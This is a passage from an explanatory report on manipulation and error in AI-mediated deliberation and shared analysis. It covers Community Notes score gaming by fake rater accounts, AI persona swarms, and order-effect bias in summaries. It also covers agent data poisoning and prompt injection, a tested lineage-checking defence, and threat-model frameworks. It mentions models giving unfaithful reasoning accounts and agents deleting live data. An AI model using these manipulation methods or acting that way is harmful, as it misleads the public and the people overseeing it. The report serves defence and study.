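Polis, a tool for large consultations, has participants vote on each other's short statements and groups people who vote alike. *Habermolt* contrasts Polis with the Habermas Machine because Polis displays the pattern of disagreement instead of reducing it to one statement. If an organiser has a language model summarise the results, most officials will read the summary instead of the pattern.

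*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of deliberations tend to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that summaries also depend on the order in which the model receives the comments. Both problems can occur without an attacker, but an organiser who knew about the order effect could exploit it by sorting the comments, and could give an innocent-sounding reason for the order, such as sorting by postcode.

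Researchers can measure omissions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes a method that extracts what a summary attributes to each speaker, then checks which speakers are missing and which views are attributed to the wrong person. Polis data would allow a simpler check. If 40% of one group voted for a statement about hacking risks and the summary never mentions hacking, anyone with the voting data can identify the omission. A consultation that collects only free-form comments doesn't have such a count.

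### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes on X is the largest example of AI-mediated group deliberation. AI systems now write many of the notes that its users rate. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025 and left the rating to people, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in an early count that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes visible each day.

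By June 2026 a single AI writer, run by the platform's own staff, was producing 52% of the notes that users rated helpful enough to display. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by those staff, describes how it works. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, two versions of Grok write drafts, several filters reject weak drafts, and another model deletes published notes that get poor early ratings. The AI writer has no special access to the platform.

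Raters can judge only the notes that get written, so they can't correct an omission by voting. In the largest feed of candidate posts, the prediction model discarded 83% of posts, including about a quarter of those on which human contributors had written successful notes. These are ordinary errors, and people can still write notes themselves. On 30% of the posts with a successful note, no AI had proposed one. But if someone altered the prediction model to skip posts by one politician, there would be no false note for anyone to notice. The operators have published the code and prompts, which helps, but a public copy can be incomplete, as Willison showed by comparing Grok's published prompts with xAI's own account.

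Indicator, which covers online deception, objects that power over the notes has moved to a tiny group of bot operators, whose settings determine which languages and topics the bots cover.

AI can write good fact-checking notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all judged the AI notes more favourably on average, by an estimated margin of about ten percentage points among centrists. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and a more neutral tone.

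That doesn't mean the AI's notes were more accurate. When raters criticised a note, they called it incorrect about equally often whether a person or the AI had written it (22.6% and 24.0%). They were more likely to call the AI's notes unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke literally. Support from people who usually disagree is good evidence that a note is acceptable to both sides, but both sides can still be wrong.

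### Faking agreement between opponents

An attacker can also fake support from people who usually disagree. The Community Notes algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice this mostly corresponds to left and right. For each note, it in effect draws a line through a graph of ratings against raters' viewpoints. A steep line means the note appeals mainly to one side. The note's score is the height of the line at the neutral viewpoint, and X displays the note if the score is above about 0.40.

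In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts whose rating histories made them look like people from different sides. Among notes with below-median scores, 7.0% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings from within the range of viewpoints these accounts reached. The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes that an attacker could imitate the full range of real raters. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note would cost $30.50, nearly all of it for ten prepaid phone plans.

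Their analysis implies that rating a note "not helpful" can raise its score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is moderately left-wing and likes it. If someone further left then rates it badly, the line tilts and its height at the neutral viewpoint rises.

The simulation covers only the core of the algorithm and was run on past data. X also looks for accounts that rate together, and a note that becomes visible attracts genuine raters who may vote it down. Several of the researchers work for X, which has since added a defence based on their results. The defence calculates a second score from ratings that X requested from contributors, and blocks a note if the two scores differ too much. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. On the researchers' figures, that would raise the cost to about $3,000, which a political campaign could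 still afford. The water authority could use the same idea. If it invited a random tenth of registered residents to vote, an attacker would have to register about 130 fake residents to get 13 into the vote.

Attackers can also suppress notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that when bad raters target a group's notes, fewer of that group's notes appear. A sudden drop could serve as a warning, but only if someone can reliably tell which notes belong to the group.

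### Malicious AI swarms

Running many convincing accounts used to take many people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas. Each would keep its own identity and memory, and together they would pursue a goal while varying their wording and adapting to how people respond. Such a swarm could make a view appear to have support across political divides, and people might treat the personas' posts as independent opinions. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) covers the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

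The 2025 article presents most of these harms as conditional and cites the best reason to doubt them. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and their co-authors reply that human labour limited that campaign and that AI would remove the limit. This answers only part of the objection, because more posts could still reach the same 1% of users.

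The evidence from 2016 is less reassuring for a consultation, where fake participants don't have to persuade anyone. The 13 fake residents get the statement through just by voting. They would also be hard to spot if each had its own writing style and a long history, because current detectors mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

Identity checks would stop most of them but could exclude real people. The article points out that millions of people online have no identification, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity. It suggests letting people verify their identity and then post anonymously. The water authority could more easily admit only people with a water account, but that would leave out many tenants.

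### When AI makes manipulation easier to detect

An auditor can test an AI summary by deleting a comment, shuffling the order or leaving out all the comments from one neighbourhood, then comparing the results over several runs. This isn't possible with a human facilitator, who can't forget a comment and write the summary again. If deleting one comment out of 500 reverses the summary's conclusion, somebody should read that comment. The original summary may have ignored a neighbourhood if leaving out its comments changes nothing. These tests require the organiser to keep the original comments, the prompt and the exact version of the model.

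Open records also let outsiders look for weaknesses. Selvam and colleagues could study Community Notes because X publishes the system's code and ratings, and X then changed the algorithm. Attackers can use the same data. The researchers estimate that processing the text of every note, the first step in predicting how the algorithm will score new ones, costs at most $20, but they still favour openness. Gudiño-Rosero sees a similar problem with detectors for planted text, since attackers can study any published detector and write text that evades it.

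AI could also help participants check a summary. The tools Forethought proposes for tracing claims to their sources could link each sentence to the comments behind it, so a resident could see whether "residents support the plan" rests on 300 comments or on three. But comments often contain personal details, so an organiser may not be able to publish them. If only the organiser or its supplier can run these checks, the checks won't protect anyone from a biased organiser.

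## Checking, tracing and withdrawing shared analysis

People can stop a false claim when sources enter an analysis, before publication, when readers reuse the analysis, or after somebody finds the error. No single defence works at all four stages.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source authentication | Forged and altered copies | A false verdict that its real author signed | Managing credentials, and less anonymity |
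| Checks before publication | Claims that conflict with evidence the checker has | Errors that the checker shares | Delay and false alarms |
| Independent rederivation | Faulty reasoning in the first analysis | False evidence that both analyses use | Up to the full cost of the original work |
| Lineage records | Copies that look like confirmation, and lost conditions | A false claim with an accurate record | Record-keeping by every author |
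| Monitoring | Errors that show up in use | Harm before the first warning | Continuing staff time |
| Withdrawal | Further adoption of a known error | Readers nobody can trace, and decisions already made | Notifying readers and redoing their work |

### Source authentication

Source authentication, like the signature on the pump assessment, shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true. Marchal and colleagues want to extend it to AI agents. Each agent would have a credential, a cryptographically secured record that might name its owner or developer, its model version and the main data behind the model. Signed records of each step would show who made a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority.

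A utility that collects two assessments of the controller could use these credentials to check whether both came from the same model. It wouldn't learn that an operator had altered the model's instructions unless the record covered those too. Marchal and colleagues consider watermarks insufficient because they mainly indicate whether AI generated something. That doesn't establish whether the content is accurate, since AI can write an accurate assessment and a person can write a false product page.

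They also warn that records of authorship could aid surveillance. If an engineer at the manufacturer wanted to report a flaw anonymously, a store that accepts only sources with credentials would reject the report.

### Checks before publication

One check before publication protects every later reader. Paying an engineer to test the controller for a week would cost the publisher a thousandth of what the utilities would spend if each tested it separately. Comparing the assessment with the manufacturer's page would be cheaper and would catch mixed-up model numbers, but not a false statement on the page itself.

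AI checkers cost less than engineers, but they can raise too many false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models whether papers from eight journals contained "clear errors" in their methods, and told them not to mention errors they were unsure about. Depending on the journal, Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97–100% of the papers, GPT-OSS in 58–95% and DeepSeek R1 in 58–86%. Thelwall looked at some of these claims, covering 30 papers, and found that some were wrong and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two papers had plausible problems, and those were too complex for him to be sure.

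Newer models may do better, but even a low false-alarm rate is a burden when corruption is rare. If one claim in 10,000 is corrupted and a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound claims, somebody will have to investigate about 100 false alarms for each corrupted claim, which the checker might also miss.

### Which claims to check

A publisher that can't check everything might check a random sample. If a fraction p of claims is corrupted and every check is reliable, the chance that n checks find at least one corrupted claim is:

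chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of claims are corrupted, 100 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If one claim in 10,000 is corrupted, that probability is only 1%, and raising it to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. If each check detects a corrupted claim only half the time, the 63% in the first case falls to 39%.

Finding one corrupted claim leaves the others in place. A store of 10,000 claims with 1% corruption contains 100 corrupted claims, and 100 random checks find one of them on average. Random sampling can therefore help estimate how common corruption is, but it is a poor way to find a single claim that an attacker has planted.

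It makes more sense to weight checks by how many people rely on a claim and what happens to them if it is wrong. Suppose a store of shared analysis contains a delivery estimate with a 5% chance of being wrong and a safety verdict with a 0.1% chance, and 1,500 people rely on each. A wrong estimate costs each person $100, and a wrong verdict costs each person $100,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,500 × $100 = $7,500 for the estimate and 0.001 × 1,500 × $100,000 = $150,000 for the verdict. Checking the verdict is therefore worth 20 times as much, even though it is 50 times less likely to be wrong.

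The number of dependants should include indirect ones, because an obscure claim may support a popular one. The publisher should also check some claims at random, since an attacker who knows the weighting can target a claim just below the cut-off.

Readers might use a source's track record to estimate how likely its claims are to be wrong. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's past statements could cost from cents to hundreds of dollars, and many readers could share the result. But an attacker can build up a good record and then use it for one important lie.

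### Independent rederivation

Rederivation means working out a conclusion again from the evidence instead of trusting the first analysis. A planted instruction would not affect a second analyst who never opened the page containing it. But a second analyst who relies on the same false test report will confirm the first one's error.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, studied 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 reviews that had combined data from these trials with other results. The reviews contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses, and the researchers reproduced 95.3% of them from the original data. The calculations were mostly sound, so repeating them wouldn't have revealed that the reviews included unreliable trials.

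When the researchers removed the retracted trials, the effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Meta-analyses of few studies were more likely to change, so having more studies limited the damage in many cases. But in 5% of the meta-analyses, every study had been retracted.

Sixty trained volunteers extracted the data, in two groups that worked independently. To reduce the work, a publisher could fully rederive only the claims with the largest expected loss and recheck one or two decisive steps in the others.

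Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two trusted agents disagree, a third "verifier" agent could examine their logs and record its own reasoning. This could resolve a disagreement over model numbers. However, nobody would call in the verifier if the first two agents agreed on a false claim.

### Lineage records

The lineage of a claim is the record of which sources and earlier claims it depends on. Forethought proposes software that would break documents into individual claims, trace each claim's citations to the original evidence and look for circular citations. A reader could then see that the five documents supporting the pump verdict all depend on one assessment, and that its condition about remote maintenance had been dropped.

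If the original assessment is wrong, an accurate lineage record leads back to a false claim. The tracing can also go wrong, and Forethought notes that errors could accumulate when language models work on each other's results. A model that identifies each link correctly 95% of the time gets all five links in a chain right only about 77% of the time.

An agent's own account of its reasoning is weak evidence of lineage because, as Marchal and colleagues point out, current models can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. A log written by the surrounding software can at least establish which documents the agent opened. Authors may not want the extra work of keeping such records, but Forethought suggests that readers could place little trust in AI output that names no sources, which would give authors a reason to name them.

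### A lineage layer between agents

Xie and colleagues built and tested a defence that uses lineage to decide what one agent may pass to another. It is software that intercepts each message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares these with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It then sorts them by colour:

- Green claims follow from confirmed ones, so the software passes them on.
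- Red claims contradict confirmed ones. The software blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
- Yellow claims do neither. What happens to them depends on the level of checking.

If the sender keeps resubmitting a red claim, the software eventually removes it and lets the rest of the message through. A yellow claim that the software can't resolve goes forward with a warning but doesn't count as confirmed.

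The researchers tested the software on three of the multi-agent frameworks from their earlier experiments and compared it with asking each agent to review its own output.

| Level of checking | Treatment of yellow claims | Runs with no false claim in the final output | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Passed on with a warning | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
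| Balanced | Verified if they come from an agent that combines, summarises or decides | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | All verified | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-review only | Not applicable | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |

The paper's figure of prevention in "at least 89% of runs" is the average for the Speed level. In LangGraph, Speed kept the false claim out of only 58.3% of final outputs when it looked like a routine instruction. When it looked like a security warning, the rate was 76.7% at all three levels, so the extra verification made no difference there.

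Strict used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed for an average gain of five percentage points. In a separate test, runs without a defence used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds, which suggests that even Speed roughly triples resource use. But the undefended runs avoided the false claim only 2.2% of the time.

When the researchers kept the checks but turned off blocking and rewriting, the success rate fell to 3.1%, although these runs still used about 35,000 tokens. A warning that doesn't stop a claim may therefore achieve very little.

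The test favoured the defence in some ways. The software verified claims with GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. The knowledge base might contain nothing that contradicts the verdict on a new pump controller. Speed would then pass the verdict on with a warning, and Strict might do the same after a resource-intensive search.

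The software also needs access to the messages, which one company can arrange for its own agents but nobody can for 1,000 separate utilities. The publisher could still use the software on the assessing agent's work. It can also process old logs to find where a false claim entered and which agents received it, which would help with a withdrawal.

### Monitoring

After publication, the publisher can watch for failed devices, conflicting test reports and complaints. These can reveal errors nobody could have recognised beforehand, but usually only after some readers have relied on them.

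In the pump example, 20 agents read the assessment each day and eight reject its verdict. If 1% of those that reject it tell the publisher why, the first report arrives after 12.5 days on average. If 10% do, it arrives after 1.25 days. Each day of delay adds 12 direct adopters, and their briefs eventually bring the total to 12/(1 − 0.6) = 30. If the publisher acts as soon as it gets a report, the higher reporting rate saves about 340 adopters. An easy way for agents to report objections could be worth more than a better check of the finished text.

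Academic publishing is much slower. Half the trials that Xu and colleagues studied took more than 21 months from publication to retraction. They also cite an estimate that journals typically take 22 months to issue a first correction after someone raises a concern. If the pump assessment took 21 months to withdraw, the last of the 1,000 utilities would have read it well over a year earlier.

Journals initiated 85% of the retractions, and authors acting alone initiated 9%. Someone other than the original author should therefore be able to withdraw a shared analysis.

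### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawal means marking an analysis as wrong and notifying or correcting everything that depends on it. Suppose the publisher takes the pump assessment down after day 10. By then, 200 agents have read it and 120 have adopted the verdict. Direct adoption stops, but the briefs stay in circulation, and with R still at 0.6 the total reaches:

120 / (1 − 0.6) = 300

Three hundred adopters is far fewer than 1,500, but most of them never read the original. A publisher that knows only who downloaded the assessment can warn at most 120 of them. To reach the rest, it needs a lineage record that also lists everything that depends on the assessment. If a recall reached every brief before anyone else read it, the total number of adopters would stay at 120. If the recall reached enough briefs to halve R, the total would be about 171.

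The recall notice should say what was wrong and whether the controller is unsafe or merely untested, so a utility that has already installed it knows whether to disconnect it.

Xu and colleagues' results show how poorly a public withdrawal can work when nobody passes it on. Of the 847 reviews, 38% appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Most of the reviews were never corrected, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% self-corrected. Removing the retracted trials would have substantially changed the results of 68 reviews, and 157 medical guideline documents had used those reviews.

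The 157 guidelines didn't necessarily give bad advice. In one of the researchers' examples, the guideline cited a review but didn't use the affected result. They also say that one retracted trial contaminates about three reviews on average, but this counts only the 312 trials that were included in at least one of these reviews. Across all 1,330 trials, the average is about 0.6 reviews per trial.

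Scientists in other fields also keep citing retracted work. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found that 60.3% of the retracted papers with any citations were cited after retraction. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a figure of 89.7% for research on brain and spinal tumours. Some of these citations may discuss the retraction rather than rely on the paper.

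A label on the original helps only people who look at it again. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that citations fell after retraction, but the median citation count was not significantly lower for papers with the word "retraction" in the title than for papers without it. Scientists who already had a copy may never have seen the new title.

Notifying the places that reuse a claim seems to work better. According to *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025), Wikipedia took a median of 3.68 years to correct a citation of a retracted paper. Corrections came sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged the citation, and later when the paper had many academic citations. These are only correlations, but the second suggests that the most influential errors may last the longest.

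Language models without web access usually fail to identify retracted papers. Thelwall gave the same three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models identified only 12–18% of them as retracted. Their answers often included the explanation that the text didn't mention a retraction, so the models seem to have relied on the abstract instead of their training. All three were wrong about 125 of the papers, compared with about 98 expected if their answers had been independent, so checking with another of these models would have helped little.

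Three papers in the comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. When the models were given the full text, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine answers. A publisher should therefore put the withdrawal notice in the document, preferably in the passage that search tools retrieve. Deleting the document would remove the notice too, and old copies without it would stay in use.

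### False alarms and captured checkers

A system for withdrawing false claims can also be misused to withdraw true ones. If purchasing agents delete a verdict whenever they receive a recall notice, a rival manufacturer could keep a safe controller off the market by sending a fake notice. Recalls therefore need the same authentication as assessments, and they should include reasons that others can check. A purchasing agent could suspend the verdict during that check instead of deleting it.

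Models can also produce false retraction claims by accident. Of the roughly 49,000 usable answers that Thelwall's models generated from full texts, 55 (0.11%) wrongly described a paper as retracted. Some included a detailed but fictitious notice, with a journal name and accusations of plagiarism. Such errors were rare, but an agent that read one of these notices in another agent's report might treat it as real.

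An attacker can also delay a real withdrawal by submitting more complaints than investigators can handle. If investigators can handle 20 reports a day and an attacker submits 200 plausible ones, a genuine report about the pump controller could wait ten days, which would eventually add 300 adopters in the example. Handling reports about the most widely used claims first would help, unless the attacker's reports concern those claims too. Requiring evidence with each report would deter some attackers but also some people with a genuine concern.

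Some checks keep out false claims but also block useful work. Xie and colleagues also tested two existing guards, one that screened whole messages and one that controlled which agent could act next. These kept the false claim out of the final output in 79% and 76% of runs, respectively. But only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without the claim, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded most of the time.

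Capturing the checker does more lasting damage. In Xie and colleagues' design, anything that contradicts a confirmed claim is marked red. If an attacker got the false pump verdict confirmed, the software would block a later, accurate test report and tell its author to rewrite it. The researchers didn't test this case, but it follows from their rules. A safer design would let strong new evidence reopen a confirmed claim and would keep a record of every report it blocked.

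A captured checker might also be strict with one manufacturer and lenient with another. Forethought proposes testing AI models with "flip tests", which swap the organisations' names in otherwise identical cases to see whether the answer changes. An outside auditor could run one on a checker by submitting two test reports that differ only in the manufacturer's name.

Honest checkers will also face attacks on their reputation. Forethought points out that unreliable sources have an incentive to claim that a tool rating them is unreliable, or even to create a rival tool. It thinks checkers will need to publish their methods, and perhaps their individual assessments, so that people can judge such accusations.

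### One common store or several

Some people want AI systems and the public to draw on a common store of checked knowledge, sometimes called a knowledge commons or a canonicity system. Everyone could see the same claims, evidence and objections, nobody would have to repeat someone else's checks, and a correction would reach everyone who used the store. Marchal and colleagues propose similar "knowledge sanctuaries" for foundational knowledge. These would be protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material, vetted by people and maintained by groups of libraries, universities and cultural institutions. They would suit well-established facts better than a verdict on a pump controller released last month.

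The main objection to a common store is that everybody inherits its errors and that it is an obvious target. Several stores may do better, depending on whether readers compare them. Suppose the budget covers four tests of each controller, and each test independently misses a dangerous flaw 30% of the time. One store could run all four tests, or four stores could run one each. In both cases the utility buys a controller only if all four tests find it safe. Suppose also that an attacker has a 2% chance of capturing any given store.

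| | One store with four tests | Four stores with one test each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wrongly approving a dangerous controller, without capture | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| The same, if the attacker wants it approved | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Chance that the attacker can block a safe controller | 2% | 7.8% |

Without an attacker, one store and four stores do equally well. With an attacker, having four makes it harder to get a dangerous controller approved but easier to block a safe one, because capturing any one store is enough to block it. Four stores are much worse than one if nobody compares them. If each utility reads just one of the four, about 31% of utilities will see a false approval when the attacker wants one.

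The figures also assume that the stores make independent errors. The formula for the effective number of sources implies that four stores that use the same model and read the same product page may provide little more evidence than one.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns of trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre tool that arrives early could therefore become hard to replace, especially if its owner has a commercial reason to make it recommend itself and disparage its rivals. Someone with an agenda could also build a tool that only looks neutral. Forethought is particularly worried about tools that judge what counts as misinformation. It expects AI to do more of the work of building them, so computing power will matter more and editorial judgement less, making it easier for irresponsible developers to compete.

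Some tool will be first anyway, so Forethought doesn't conclude that responsible developers should wait. It recommends systems that outsiders can inspect, and suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate other people's tools instead of building their own. Such inspection and evaluation would help users find out when their trust is misplaced, but wouldn't by themselves make users switch tools.

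People can share a record of evidence without all relying on the same assessor. Marchal and colleagues favour knowledge systems that are decentralised and open to revision, but accept that shared resources may need some central moderation to limit pollution. Forethought's design for provenance tracing includes public databases in which people can endorse or object to each link between a claim and its evidence. For the pump controller, such a database could hold the test reports, the assessment, its conditions and any recall notices. Several assessors could then publish separate verdicts on that record, and a purchasing agent could compare them before buying. The assessors would still need to run some tests of their own, because a false report in the shared database would otherwise mislead them all.

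## What a threat model for shared knowledge and deliberation should cover

A publisher of shared analysis can take much of its threat model from existing security frameworks. But these were written mainly for one organisation's systems, so they help less once a false claim has spread to other organisations' documents.

### What existing frameworks cover

STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A modeller using it on the pump assessment would ask whether somebody could impersonate the publisher or edit the finished text. None of the six categories covers a genuine publisher signing a false verdict.

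NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI is closer to the problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) credits it with covering poisoned knowledge bases, backdoors in shared models and instructions that spread from agent to agent. The taxonomy also recommends countermeasures, including spotlighting, which marks retrieved text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. In Microsoft's experiments, a form of spotlighting cut the success rate of prompt injections from over 50% to below 2%. But marking a manufacturer's page as outside text doesn't help a model judge whether its claims are true.

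MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* gives May 2026 as the date of the current release. Several of its entries fit shared analysis well:

- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers content that attackers place where an agent's tools will retrieve it. The definition includes "false or misleading information" as well as hidden instructions, so a plain lie counts. It refers to content on the victim's own system, which describes a utility's document store better than a manufacturer's website.
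- MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers lasting changes to an agent's behaviour through its memory or the earlier messages in a conversation.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers tools that attackers have altered, including effects on the processes downstream of them.

CyberDefenders calls ATLAS "adversary-centric", and like NIST's taxonomy it leaves out accidents such as mixed-up model numbers.

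OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for AI agents comes closest to describing reuse. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it includes cascading failures, in which one compromised agent poisons those downstream, and people's tendency to approve whatever an agent presents confidently. It also covers agents that do damage without an attacker, such as by deleting live data after a hallucination. The recommended controls include checking everything an agent writes to memory, recording its source, and being able to undo it. A company can apply these controls to its own agents, but one utility can't undo what another utility's agent has stored.

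### How the March 2026 review scored the frameworks

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on how well they cover the risks of multi-agent systems. They had a generative AI model search long technical descriptions of such systems, and it found about 1,700 candidate threats. A certified specialist in AI agents reviewed these, and the final list had 193 items in nine categories. For each item, a framework scored 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2.

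| Framework | Coverage |
|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance for agents | 65.3% |
| US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% |
| Lowest of the 16 (Defense Innovation Unit guidelines) | 6.2% |

STRIDE wasn't among the 16, and NIST's attack taxonomy has no separate score because the review treats it as a companion to the Risk Management Framework. Even OWASP's guidance scored a 3 on only 14.5% of items.

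The weakest category was non-determinism (average score 1.23), the tendency of models to behave differently on the same task. Data leakage (1.34) and the exploitation of trust between agents (1.37) came next. The non-determinism gap matters for the pump assessment because an agent that confuses two model numbers on Monday might get them right on Tuesday, so a publisher that tests it once could miss the fault.

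The percentages are less reliable than they look. The abstract says that no framework covers most of any category, but OWASP's guidance averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, so it must score at least 2 on more than half of those items. Coverage also depends on how finely the researchers divided each category. Data leakage has 34 items, while injection has seven. NIST was at a disadvantage because the researchers had the model exclude threats that NIST had already documented for single models. The review also describes the spring 2025 version of ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new techniques for attacking agents, including context poisoning, that were added that autumn, so ATLAS might score higher now.

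More fundamentally, the review concerns agents that work together and share memory and tools, whereas the purchasing agents at 1,000 utilities share only a document. OWASP's 65.3% therefore doesn't mean its guidance covers about two-thirds of the ways the pump verdict could go wrong.

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) argues that securing each agent separately can't deal with threats that arise between agents. He proposes a field called multi-agent security, which would cover even agents that affect each other only through a shared environment. A published assessment is one such environment. However, his paper is a research agenda, and a publisher needs a template it can fill in.

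### A procedure for shared analysis

The following steps combine the usual parts of a threat model with what the experiments on adoption, spread and withdrawal suggest.

1. Name the claims to protect and the decisions that depend on them. Include each claim's conditions and the product version it covers, since a reader can lose either one. A claim that nobody acts on needs little protection.
2. Draw the reuse graph. Start from the claim, follow every known reader forward, and mark where the map ends. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, point out that traditional threat modelling assumes a stable set of components, while agents from different organisations can join or leave in the middle of a task. The graph therefore needs a date and a time for redrawing it.
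3. List who or what could cause harm. Rescorla names the model's provider, its customers, the sources of its training data, and the outside data and systems it uses. To these, add participants, insiders, the operator, the model itself and honest mistakes. Rescorla notes that people usually treat mistakes as a matter of AI safety and attacks as a matter of AI security, but a utility that connects the wrong controller needs protection from both.
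4. Mark the entry points and shared dependencies. Two assessors may look independent on the graph but use the same model or the same test report.
5. Estimate reach and R, as ranges if necessary. Count the readers of the original separately from the readers of later documents, because different defences protect them.
6. Find the decisions that people can't reverse. These need stronger evidence, or a delay that gives a correction time to arrive.
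7. Set times for detection and withdrawal, and work out how many reports or checks it would take to meet them.
8. Consider attacks on the checkers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the case of a fictional robotics company and found that the tests and reviews meant to show that a system is safe can themselves be a route for attack. For each checker, write down what happens if someone deceives it, captures it or overwhelms it.
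9. Record the assumptions and who may revise them. Barrett and colleagues would have the decision-maker also list what they don't understand and whether it matters, and check that each simplification is true enough for the decision. They haven't yet tried out their tests of whether a decision-maker really understands the case.

### The procedure applied to the pump controller

| Part of the threat model | Entry |
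|---|---|
| Claim and decision | "This model is safe to connect to a network", with its conditions. A utility uses it to decide whether to connect the controller |
| Reuse graph | Product page → assessment → 1,000 purchasing agents → one brief per adopter → three readers per brief → unknown |
| Who or what could cause harm | The manufacturer, an intruder who wants a way into a water system, the publisher's staff, the assessing agent's operator, the model, a mix-up of model numbers |
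| Entry points | Retrieved pages, the agent's memory and instructions, the model's training data, the publisher's document store, every brief |
| Shared dependencies | One assessment and one product page, and perhaps one model behind many of the agents |
| Reach and R | 12 direct adopters a day for 50 days, R = 0.6, 1,500 adopters in total if nobody intervenes |
| Irreversible decision | Connecting the controller, because an intruder may get in before the utility disconnects it |
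| Times | First report within three days, withdrawal after day 5 |
| Attacks on the checkers | Fake recall notices, floods of complaints, a false test report that a checker has confirmed |
| Assumptions | Adoption stays at 60%, each brief reaches three new readers, the publisher can verify a report in two days |
| Who may revise it | A named person at the publisher, after any change of model or instructions and whenever a utility supplies contrary evidence |

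The causes in the third row differ in how much evidence supports them. MITRE's catalogue grades a technique as feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By that standard, planting a plausible false document is at least feasible, since Park and colleagues got agents to adopt false write-ups. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions nearly counts as realized, although xAI never said who made it. A model with a broad hidden loyalty doesn't yet count as feasible, because researchers have built only narrow versions. A publisher with little money could start with the better-supported threats.

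The publisher should also check the deadlines. Eight purchasing agents a day reject the verdict, so 24 will have rejected it by the end of day 3. About 9% of rejecting agents must report their reasons for the publisher to have a 90% chance of receiving at least one report by then. If only 1% do, the chance is 21%, and the publisher should either make reporting easier or stop assuming that it can withdraw the assessment by day 5.

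A delay before the irreversible step would help too. Suppose every utility waits seven days between accepting the verdict and connecting the controller. If the publisher withdraws the assessment on day 10, only the 36 direct adopters from the first three days will have connected it. The other 84 can still cancel if the recall notice reaches them in time.

### Comparing interventions

Withdrawing the assessment after day 10 leaves a total of 300 adopters, or about 171 if the publisher also cuts R to 0.3. Withdrawing it after day 5 halves the number of direct adopters from 120 to 60, which brings the total to 60 / (1 − 0.6) = 150 with R still at 0.6, or about 86 with R cut to 0.3.

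Earlier withdrawal reduces the total more here, but halving R would reduce it more if R were above two-thirds. Halving R multiplies the total by (1 − R) / (1 − R/2), which is less than one half when R is above two-thirds.

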